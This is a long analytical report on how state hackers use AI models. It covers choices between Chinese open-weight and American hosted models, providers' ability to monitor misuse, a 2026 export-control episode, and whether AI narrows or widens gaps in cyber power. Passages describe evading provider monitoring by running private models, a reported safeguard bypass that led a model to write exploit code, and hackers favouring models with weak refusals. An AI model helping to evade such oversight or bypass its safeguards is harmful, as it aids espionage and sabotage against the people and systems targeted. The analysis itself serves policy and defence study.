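The risk of using a Chinese-hosted service depends on whom the hackers work for. *China's AI Surge* (2025), by the security company Armis, notes that a 2017 law requires Chinese companies to help state intelligence when asked. A team that works for Beijing loses little if Beijing can see what it does. A Russian or American team using the service would reveal its targets to China, just as Chinese teams reveal theirs to the United States when they use Claude.

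DeepSeek's models are available both as a service and as a download, so a finding that hackers used DeepSeek does not establish who could see their activity.

TeamT5 says Chinese hackers like DeepSeek because it is cheap, performs well, has weak safeguards and is easy to customise. In a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, the firm's chief analyst, Charles Li, said Western models are "highly sought-after" but take much more effort to misuse. These reasons don't include fear of being watched, so some hackers may have escaped American monitoring simply because they wanted a cheap model that rarely refuses.

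Cost matters because agents process so much text. The US security company CrowdStrike found that a Chinese group called Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October 2026, mostly using DeepSeek. Help Net Security reports that the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion. At the prices AISI paid for its range tests, that many tokens would cost about $1,190 with Anthropic's Opus models, $640 with GLM-5.2 and $17 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The comparison is rough because the mix of text read and written differs between tasks.

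A large open-weight model is also expensive to run privately. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any single AI chip has. This fits TeamT5's view that Kimi K3 costs too much for the hackers TeamT5 tracks, though a well-funded agency could afford the machines.

At least one group may have run AI on a victim's computers instead of using a rival's service. In September, Google reported Chinese-linked use of AI on hacked networks. It suspects that UNC6508 was responsible and that the model was open-weight, according to Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* adds that this left less of a trail than a commercial service would have. Secrecy may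 therefore matter more to this group than to those TeamT5 describes.

### A hacking-tool company that used ChatGPT

Some Chinese hackers do use American models. CyCraft, a cybersecurity firm, found a public shared drive with thousands of Chinese-language screenshots, some as recent as February 2026. They came from a company of about ten people that sells hacking software for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000). Its customers included at least four hacking groups. One group's activity overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs.

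During an attack on a Western think tank, the hackers copied an employee's database from the encrypted messaging app Signal. They asked ChatGPT to help them build a tool to decrypt it, according to screenshots that Bloomberg reviewed. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it is committed to identifying and disrupting misuse. That statement doesn't establish whether OpenAI had noticed these users.

The case became known because the company was careless, even though the company had used a service that its provider could monitor. The request for help decrypting a message database would have been hard to judge on its own, since a forensic investigator might need the same help. A provider would have needed other evidence, such as the user's earlier requests, to recognise an attack.

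The case also shows that one supplier can expose several customers. A provider that identified the toolmaker might have found leads to all four groups, even if none of them had used ChatGPT.

### Whether the period of visibility is closing

Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, thinks American companies are losing their ability to observe foreign hackers. The main concern in *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) is that the makers of Chinese models do not report misuse, which makes attacks using those models harder to trace and stop. Lee considers TeamT5's findings more consequential than the attack on Taiwan's government because they suggest that AI could change who can "see" the attacker.

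Others have made parts of the same argument. Just Security argued that Anthropic could discover and stop GTG-1002 only because the group used a proprietary model. CNAS's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) predicted that most AI-enabled attacks would be less visible, and warned that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities. Dakota Cary, now a consultant at the security firm SentinelOne, told Infosecurity Magazine that Chinese open-weight models are running "well beyond anyone's oversight".

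The argument is strong for information that only a provider has. With an open-weight model, no company can see the requests, identify the user or warn a target before the attack begins. A Chinese provider might see the requests and identify the user, but the United States would learn this only if the provider or the Chinese government chose to share it.

It is weaker as a claim about attacks in general, because investigators have other evidence. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of Vapor Panda's agents, including the operator's instructions in Chinese. Kaspersky found that AI does not yet make intrusions fundamentally harder to detect, because the "intelligent" work happens on the attacker's side and the victim's machines face familiar attacks. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you’ve got this* also studies hackers' use of AI from the files they leave behind.

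Lee also describes an older Chinese operation in which the authorities used other evidence. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web domains behind QScan and QTRouter, tools for scanning networks and relaying traffic. They were built by a contractor whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The scanner's machines reported to central domains, which the authorities could seize. Hackers who run a private model may still depend on such domains for other parts of an attack. But the operation had begun in May 2018, so acting on this kind of evidence can take years.

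AI may weaken this evidence too. Lawfare reports that an espionage group called SilkParasite uses AI to develop and test its own malware and often changes its tools, which makes its operations harder to link. Defenders might detect each intrusion without realising that the same group was behind them all.

### The pull of stronger closed models

A lead in closed models could keep some hackers on American services. The toolmaker used ChatGPT for a difficult technical job, and Slime22 used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company. Vapor Panda also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify. A team could use DeepSeek for routine scanning and a better American model for the steps where DeepSeek fails. This would reveal fewer of its targets to the American provider, but those might include the best-defended ones, which the team most wants to keep secret.

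Foreign hackers have less reason to use American models than the published gap in capability suggests, because they normally get only the public versions, with the safeguards on. Those in Anthropic's latest hacking cases used nothing stronger than Opus models, and GLM-5.2 had already matched one of these on short tasks. As American companies make their public services safer, foreign hackers have less reason to use them and expose their activity.

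### Who appears in public reports

Public reports are a poor guide to which models state hackers prefer. Anthropic can report only on people it caught using Claude. Google Threat Intelligence Group sees more because it combines evidence from Gemini with its own research and Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. TeamT5 and CyCraft depend more on what hackers leave exposed.

Suppose that 100 state operations use AI, 30 on American services and 70 on private machines. If the American companies catch and publish 10 of the 30, and investigators find files from 5 of the 70, then two-thirds of the published cases involve American services, although only 30% of the operations used them.

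Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If American companies report fewer state hackers next year, the hackers may have moved to private models, safeguards may have stopped them earlier, or the companies may have missed more of them.

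## Whether AI raises weaker cyber powers or widens the leaders' margin

A state without a frontier laboratory can pay for access to an American model or download a Chinese one. How much this helps it catch up with the strongest cyber powers depends on what else a cyber operation requires.

### What a state needs besides a model

In *No Shortcuts* (2022), a book about why states struggle to build military cyber forces, the political scientist Max Smeets lists five inputs: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. He puts people first. A force needs developers and operators, but also system administrators, linguists and lawyers. Infrastructure means the servers hackers use to direct an attack and the test networks where they rehearse it. A state also needs intelligence about its targets, such as who maintains a power company's control system, and legal authority to act.

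The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, graded 15 states in *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021). It placed only the United States in the top tier. China, Russia, Britain and four others were in the second, and Iran, North Korea, Vietnam, Japan and three others were in the third. Japan's ranking shows that wealth and good engineers are not enough to reach a higher tier.

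AI affects each input differently.

| Input | What AI can supply | What becomes scarcer |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | Routine coding, scanning, translation and sorting of stolen files | Officers who can direct many agents and spot their mistakes |
| Exploits and tools | Exploits for published flaws, replacements for detected malware | Exploits for the best-defended targets that rivals' models miss |
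| Covert infrastructure | Setting up and maintaining servers | Internet addresses that nobody has linked to the state, and computers for running models privately |
| Intelligence on targets | Searches of public records and stolen mail | Human sources and knowledge of closed networks |
| Authority and organisation | Drafts of plans and legal reviews | Officials' time to read and approve them |

When AI makes labour cheap, an agency can attack more targets, but doing so strains its other resources. Attacking ten times as many targets gives defenders about ten times as many chances to identify the agency's servers. It also requires ten times as many approvals, unless the government lets officers decide for themselves. The need for approvals probably limits a service with strict legal oversight more than it limits North Korea's.

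### The levelling and amplifying arguments

Suppose a strong state has 5,000 hackers and a weak one has 200, a ratio of 25 to 1. If AI can replace hackers, and each state rents enough of it to do the work of 1,000 people, the totals become 6,000 and 1,200, and the ratio falls to 5 to 1. If AI instead makes each hacker five times as productive, the totals become the equivalent of 25,000 and 1,000. The ratio is then unchanged, but the strong state's margin grows from 4,800 to 24,000. The more AI depends on skilled people, therefore, the less it helps weaker states catch up and the more it adds to the lead of states that already have those people.

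Frontier AI may help weaker cyber powers catch up by reducing their need for skilled labour. Woodward and Rogoyski think this need has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that frontier AI is removing it. Restricting the best models may not preserve the leaders' advantage for long. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argues that better software around other models gives them similar abilities, so a ban at best delays the problem briefly.

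Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that denying China chips speeds up the spread of AI. They say three years of American chip controls did not open a lasting gap and may have pushed Chinese companies to build cheap models and give them away. On OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. But OpenRouter's users can easily switch to whatever is cheapest, so its traffic is a poor measure of hacking ability. Chinese companies might also have improved as fast without the controls.

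The argument that AI widens the leaders' margin rests on their greater resources and access. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, so they can run far more agents than anyone else. Their agencies may also get new models before the public does. Large agencies have networks for practice, and their records of past operations could serve as training data. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, mentions leaked documents that appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and potentially for training AI to support them.

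Trained staff may matter most. If 100 agents each need a human decision once an hour, and each decision takes six minutes, they keep ten officers busy. These figures are plausible, since GTG-1002's operators spent between 2 and 20 minutes on each review. At that ratio, a service with 500 officers could supervise 5,000 agents, while one with 20 could supervise only 200. Better agents would need fewer decisions, which would weaken the amplifying effect.

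### North Korea, Iran, Russia and two middle powers

North Korea is the clearest example of AI narrowing the gap with leading cyber powers. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies, to earn money for their government. They could not write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited their number, and Anthropic concluded that AI had removed this limit. The workers did ordinary programming, though, and were not breaking into defended networks. North Korea's hackers were already formidable. The FBI blamed them for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, before AI agents could do most of an intrusion.

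On the public evidence, Iran has gained less. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of Gemini among the state hackers it tracked, for tasks such as research and phishing. In October 2024, OpenAI had described a more threatening group, CyberAv3ngers, which the US government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The group had broken into controllers with default passwords or none at American water utilities, and later asked ChatGPT about default passwords for other industrial equipment. OpenAI judged that the answers gave the group nothing it could not have got from public tools.

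Russia had the people and targets for cyber operations but no frontier AI laboratory. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that it linked, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military intelligence group APT28. The malware sent requests through Hugging Face to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and ran the commands it returned. The commands listed a computer's details and copied documents, and an experienced hacker could have written them in minutes. The mail and drone software that GTG-20006 stole using Claude were much more valuable. Russia could therefore use foreign models to strengthen an already strong intelligence service, which shows that a state can lag in AI and still gain a lot from it in cyber operations.

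In March 2026 the security company Bitdefender reported that Transparent Tribe, a group it links to Pakistan, a middle power, had used AI to mass-produce malware in little-known programming languages, mainly for use against the Indian government. The programs were often unstable and full of logical errors, and Bitdefender considered them a step backwards in quality. They could still burden defenders, whose security products may not recognise so many unfamiliar files.

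The United Arab Emirates bought cyber capability from abroad before AI could help. Reuters reported in 2019 that the country had hired more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives and bought Karma, a tool for breaking into iPhones, from a foreign supplier. Karma worked against hundreds of targets until Apple's updates made it far less effective at the end of 2017. A strong model could now do some of the work of those hired experts and help replace an exploit that no longer works. But if the UAE used a model hosted by an American company, that company could see the work, and if it downloaded a model instead, it would depend on what others chose to publish.

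None of these cases shows a gain large enough to move a state from the third tier to the second. They mostly show weak operators doing more work and strong ones working faster.

### The licence order of June 2026

The United States tested its power to withhold models in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. Compliance Week reports that the order told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release. The NSA director would decide which models qualified. The order did not authorise compulsory licensing.

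On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

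The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

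Harvard Law Review explains that the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, was an "is informed" notice under the export rules. Such a notice imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He finds its legal basis plausible but unsettled. A model's weights fit the rules best, but they never leave the developer's computers when a foreigner uses the service. Some of a model's answers, such as attack code, might count as controlled technology. The rules are least likely to cover use of the service itself, because they have not traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as an export.

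The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the government had described only a narrow bypass, and only verbally. Anthropic later tested the same tasks on older models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the order did not keep any special hacking ability from foreigners. But the government has not published its evidence, and Anthropic had a large commercial interest in getting its model back.

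On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic's account mentions only American organisations regaining access then, while talks about its foreign partners continued. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Cyber Security News (2026) quotes commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which said that exports of the models no longer needed a licence. Users worldwide regained Fable 5 on 1 July, with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

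The interruption lasted 18 days for most foreign users. According to AISI, the length of task that the best models can complete has recently doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate it grows by about 9 per cent in 18 days, so the delay alone did little damage. Attackers lost even less, because the Claude models that hackers had used in the espionage and crime cases reported by Anthropic stayed online.

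The order did more damage to trust. *Fable of the Mythos Saga*, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, was published by the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a US think tank. It reported the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, and argued that such improvised controls could help China. CEPA, another US think tank, thinks European and Asian customers began to look for more predictable suppliers. Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders, but it must have trained the model long before the order.

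Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) noted in August that the settlement had produced no published standard for what triggers such an order or ends it. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again, and that government concerns had also forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research. The episode therefore left the US government with more insight into frontier models.

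### Which governments have the restricted models

The NSA's access is the best documented, although the evidence comes from unnamed people. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Claude Mythos Preview, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to a later Financial Times report, relayed in TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the NSA first examined its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive uses. TechSpot reported that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the agency to adapt the model for it. It is not known whether the NSA has used Mythos in a live operation.

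The engineers and the lack of safeguards probably help the NSA more than early access does. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, thirty days' early access to a new model gives about a 16 per cent advantage in task length. But a public version that refuses to write exploits may be useless for the job, however long the tasks it can complete.

Allied governments have less access. Fortune (2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had Mythos through Glasswing before the order. There is no public evidence that allied spy agencies use the model to attack. Britain's AISI learned what Fable 5 could do by helping test its safeguards before release, but this did not give British hackers a tool. In early July the European Commission had GPT-5.5-Cyber and was still negotiating for Mythos. An Emirati minister told Axios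 that trusted partners should help shape the controls instead of having them imposed.

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, published an article in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Martin reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities and a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure. Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he did not mention China's own cyber operations. His article supports both sides of the argument. He warned that some countries could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, which would widen the leaders' margin, but also that AI was drastically lowering the barriers to attack. He criticised foreign export controls and closed models and presented AI as an international public good, a position that suits China because its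 companies give their models away.

### What dependent states can build

Woodward and Rogoyski examine the options of states that do not produce frontier models and conclude that training one is out of reach for nearly all of them. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, compared with about 5 megawatts for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. The cost of keeping up also compounds each year, and the researchers who can do the work are few and expensive.

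They think that running models under national control is affordable, and they give rough costs.

| What a state can secure | Rough cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Its own computers for running open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government cuts off access |
| Control of data, with legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreigners can see sensitive information |
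| Models adapted to national languages and needs | Single-digit millions per model | The market ignores local needs |
| Experts who can test and operate models | Tens of millions a year | The state cannot judge or use what it has |

Important organisations should have at least two AI suppliers, preferably from different countries, and should store an open-weight model in their own country and practise switching to it. They also need the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. A state without them would have to rent computers, perhaps from the country whose restrictions it feared.

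One objection is that export controls on software fail. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, but the methods spread through publications and free software, and the government had largely given up by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that a control which fails slowly can still do harm, since a state may be locked out for months while attackers improve. Their reply is stronger for defence than for espionage, because a spy agency can often wait.

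A state may not need the capacity to build a frontier model from scratch. A middle power with good hackers might improve an open-weight model through further training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and add records of its own operations. That would still require considerable computing power and expertise, but far less than starting from scratch. The resulting model would probably be strongest against the kinds of targets the state already knew how to attack.

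A harder problem is that their fallback also depends on other governments. China could stop its companies from publishing their best models. In July 2026, after reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, 179 company founders and other firms urged it not to restrict publication itself. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others made a similar case, arguing that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models. A state that has already downloaded the weights can keep using them, but it may not get the next version.

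Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want dependent states to negotiate guaranteed access as well. Such guarantees may not be enough. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because the United States could deny others the use of GPS in a crisis. Europe could afford to duplicate GPS, but keeping up with the rising cost of frontier AI would be much harder.

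### Espionage volume, advanced exploits and defence

AI mostly helps weaker states increase the volume of their espionage. Known flaws and stolen passwords still open many networks, cheap models can exploit them, and a small intelligence service gains proportionally more from extra labour than a large one does. The largest services will still collect the most because they have more computers and more people to supervise agents and interpret what they steal. A third-tier state may soon spy as widely as a second-tier state did a few years ago, but still not get into the same protected networks.

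Advanced exploits favour the leaders, above all the United States. The NSA can combine an unrestricted model with its own experts, undisclosed software flaws and help from the model's developer. The margin from each new model is likely to shrink within months, as it did between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, but the margin from people and access already gained will last longer. China is best placed to follow, and Russia can make good use of whatever China publishes. North Korea, Iran and Pakistan will probably fall further behind on the hardest targets.

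Defence depends less on a state's rank as an attacker. Countries with competent institutions and access to American models, such as Britain and Japan, can gain from AI without owning a frontier laboratory. A country restricted to open-weight models is at a disadvantage mainly against attackers with better models, for now the United States and possibly China. It can use the same models as criminals and most other states, and its safety against them will depend on whether its ministries and power companies install security fixes.

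## From network access to political effect

Breaking into the networks of a rival's ministries and power companies does not by itself produce the lasting political effect that a decisive advantage requires. Long before AI could hack, scholars were debating whether cyber operations can produce such an effect, and their main cases are Iran and Ukraine.

### Three uses of access

Suppose hackers have entered the office network of a power company. They can copy its emails and engineering plans, which is espionage. They can leave a hidden program to cut the power in a future crisis, which is called pre-positioning. Or they can attack now by opening the circuit breakers and blacking out a city. Lewis (2012), in *In Defense of Stuxnet*, dates states' use of hacking for intelligence to the 1980s and cyber attacks by armed forces to the 1990s.

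Success at spying does not reliably predict success at causing damage. A spy only has to read files. To black out a power grid, an attacker has to reach the machines that control the breakers, learn how the power company runs them and send commands that the equipment will accept. Partial success is also less useful to the attacker. Half the files may still be useful to a spy, but opening half the breakers may not cause a blackout, because power can flow along other lines. Spying can also go unnoticed for years, while a blackout prompts the company to look for the intruder.

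The December 2015 blackout in western Ukraine gives a rough measure of how much longer sabotage can take than spying. Lennart Maschmeyer reconstructs the preparation in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Sandworm, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, sent its first deceptive emails in May 2014 and reached the control systems about five months later. It then took another fourteen months to learn how to operate them. So nearly three-quarters of the time came after a spy could have started collecting intelligence. AI models have since completed a simulated attack on industrial controls, but a real grid has equipment and staff that no test range reproduces.

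### Stuxnet and the cost of a careful attack

Stuxnet, widely attributed to American and Israeli planners, attacked the high-speed centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz, in Iran. An early version closed valves in six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant and fed the operators false readings. It was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The institute suggests that attacking only a third of the groups could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious.

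In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than normal breakage would explain. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) thought Stuxnet could have been the cause. Dawn reports that two months later they were more confident and put the loss at 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges installed. They also concluded that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion and used up Iran's limited supply of spare centrifuges.

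The effect on enriched uranium production, which mattered most, was small. CBS News cited diplomats who had seen International Atomic Energy Agency records and expected them to show steady or slightly higher output over the year. Albright and Stricker wrote in *Iran’s Nuclear Program in 2011* that Iran had largely recovered by the end of 2011.

Jon Lindsay concluded in his 2013 article *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. Many writers had instead taken Stuxnet as proof that such weapons let the weak attack the strong cheaply and anonymously. Lindsay defended his view a year later in *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters with Kello. His argument has three premises.

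1. Physical sabotage takes years of reconnaissance and planning, which only a few organisations can afford. The US government reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, and that sum leaves out the agencies' existing staff and equipment.
2. The attack works only while it stays secret, so the attacker has to limit the damage. Stuxnet reduced the plant's efficiency and did not wreck it.
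3. Surprise gives a temporary advantage, which is useful only if the attacker follows up with military force.

AI weakens the first premise most. It can do much of the programming and the study of industrial manuals, so a similar operation should need fewer experts. But the attackers would still need detailed intelligence about the target plant, and probably copies of its equipment to test on. AI barely affects the second premise, because a plant manager who sees a thousand machines fail at once will investigate, however easily the attacker wrote the code. It doesn't affect the third, which concerns what happens after the attack.

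### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's explanation applies to cyber operations in general. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, like planting a spy in a ministry, because it turns the victim's own systems against the victim and fails if the victim notices. An attacker wants speed (a short time from starting work to producing the effect), intensity (severe effects on many targets) and control (effects that happen as planned and nowhere else). He argues that improving one tends to reduce the other two. Hackers in a hurry learn less about the target and make mistakes. Hackers who enter more systems are more likely to be caught in one of them. Careful hackers need more time or must settle for smaller effects.

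He tests this on five Russian operations against Ukraine.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before election day |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for six hours | Staff switched to manual control |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes | The hackers entered wrong network addresses, and the attempt at physical damage failed |
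| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers in Ukraine disabled | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets hit | The hackers kept its spread under control |

Only NotPetya, which destroyed data through an update to popular accounting software, measurably weakened Ukraine. It cost the country about 0.5 per cent of its yearly output, whereas the World Bank estimates that output fell by about 29 per cent in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion. The United States imposed sanctions on Russia over NotPetya, and Ukraine kept moving closer to the European Union.

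The five cases support the trilemma less firmly than the table suggests. Maschmeyer's figure of 31 months for the second grid attack starts from the May 2014 emails that also began the first. Counted from the first blackout, the second attack took only twelve months, though it was more ambitious. Sandworm also began work on BadRabbit before NotPetya, so the two periods overlap. Nearly all the evidence comes from one group's attacks on one country. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, objected that the theory ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. That version of the theory would matter most for a decisive advantage, since no goal is more important.

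AI can probably improve all three variables at once by mapping networks faster and writing more reliable code. An attacker could then achieve the same intensity and control in months instead of years. The trade-off would remain, because each additional system is another chance of discovery. If the chance of discovery in any one system is 1 per cent each month, an intruder in 100 systems has a 63 per cent chance of being discovered in at least one of them within the month. The false successes that AI agents report are also a bigger problem for a saboteur than for a spy, because a saboteur may discover the error only when the attack has no effect. Maschmeyer expected AI to help attackers control large operations and to help defenders detect them, so he thought the trilemma would last.

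### The short life of cyber weapons

Max Smeets argued in 2018 that cyber weapons stop working sooner than tanks and missiles. A cyber weapon needs a vulnerability, a way to reach it and a payload, the code that does the harm. The weapon fails if the defender removes any of these. How long it lasts depends on the type of vulnerability and the skill of both sides, and a state has to keep paying for replacements. Smeets concluded that this favours great powers because they can afford the replacements.

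An attacker can sometimes use a cyberweapon more than once. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that the attacker can reuse it until the target has detected the attack, found the flaw, analysed the code and made a fix. Disguising the weapon can delay this.

AI makes this constraint less of a burden for attackers, who can replace lost weapons faster, but it may also tighten the constraint, because defenders have similar models. A state preparing one large strike would have to keep hundreds of weapons working until the chosen day, against targets that change their software every week. With AI, it could test and replace the weapons continuously, but the targets would have more chances to notice the testing.

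### Cyber operations in wars from 2022 to 2026

About an hour before the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers wiped tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that was owned by the US company Viasat and used by Ukraine's armed forces. The attack also cut the remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first described a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the satellite link had been a backup and that the army mainly relied on other lines. Even Ukrainian officials therefore had difficulty measuring the effect.

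Later attacks on Ukraine varied widely in preparation time and effect. In April 2022 defenders stopped an attack on the power grid. That October Sandworm caused an outage on the same day as a mass missile attack. Mandiant estimated that the group might have prepared the part of its operation aimed at the grid's controls in as little as two months. This was much faster than in 2015, which suggests that experience can relax the trilemma even without AI. In December 2023 hackers disabled Kyivstar, which had about 24 million mobile customers, after at least seven months inside its network. Kyivstar restored its services within about a week, and Ukraine's security service reported no serious effect on military communications.

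Wilde finds in *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach* that a decade of Russian cyber attacks on Ukraine's civilian infrastructure achieved no discernible military or political objective and backfired by rallying people behind Ukraine. But Ukraine may be an unusually hard target, because it had years of practice and extensive foreign help, and its grid operators could still run old equipment by hand.

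During Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, Predatory Sparrow, a group that many researchers link to Israel, attacked Iran's Bank Sepah and destroyed about $90 million in cryptocurrency held by the exchange Nobitex. But aircraft did the main damage to Iran's nuclear programme, including at Natanz, which Stuxnet had attacked about fifteen years earlier.

In December 2025, hackers attacked about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, reported that the hackers damaged control equipment at the farms. But the farms kept generating electricity, and nobody lost heat.

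The most successful operation was part of the US seizure of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command had helped clear a path for the aircraft. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that a cyber attack cut the power to most of Caracas for a few minutes, and for up to 36 hours in some districts near the base where Maduro was staying. A few minutes were enough because the soldiers were already on their way, which fits Lindsay's third premise. But because more than 150 aircraft took part, the cyber attack's contribution is hard to isolate.

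### The case for a disarming strike

None of these cases involved an attack on most of a country's important systems at once, which is what believers in a decisive cyber advantage have in mind. The US defence think tank CSBA compared cyber warfare with air power in the 1930s, when no major power had yet used its full air force against another advanced state. On this view, the results so far have been modest because states have used so little force. A chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (Perkovich and Levite, 2017) argues that a "digital Pearl Harbor" makes sense and is possible.

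AI strengthens the case by removing the shortage of operators. In 2015, Sandworm's hackers opened the breakers by hand and disconnected about thirty substations. Thousands of AI agents could each learn one substation, telephone exchange or fuel depot, and all act in the same minute. The effect could grow faster than the number of targets, because victims share repair crews and spare parts. If a country has 50 repair teams and each restores one substation a day, it can repair 50 disabled substations in a day, but with 1,000 disabled, the last customers wait twenty days for power.

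Physical damage would take longer to repair. In 2007 engineers at a US government laboratory in Idaho wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands that connected it to the grid out of phase. Utilities can wait years for a new large transformer, so an attacker who destroyed many of them could cause power shortages that manual switching would not solve.

The most dangerous version would target military command. The attacker would need to blind the rival's radars and cut its communications for only perhaps an hour, while using missiles and aircraft to destroy the weapons that could strike back. The operation in Caracas worked similarly, but against a much weaker opponent with no nuclear weapons.

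There are four obstacles between network access and political effect. First, many of the most important systems are isolated. A British missile submarine on patrol has no internet connection to attack, and its commander carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed. An attacker would need to have compromised the submarine's systems earlier, during maintenance or through a supplier. Stuxnet crossed this kind of gap, but it took years of work to attack a single plant.

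The attacker also cannot be sure of the result. Martin Libicki (2011) points out that what an attacker thinks it has done may differ from what actually happened. This matters far more for a disarming strike than for a blackout. Suppose the rival has 20 independent means of nuclear retaliation and the attack has a 95 per cent chance of disabling each. The chance of disabling all 20 is only 36 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is 82 per cent, which leaves nearly a one in five chance that the rival can still retaliate. If the 20 systems share software, the attacker might disable them all through one flaw, or fail against all of them because of an update it had not noticed. Better AI could improve these odds, but the attacker could not measure them by rehearsing on the real systems.

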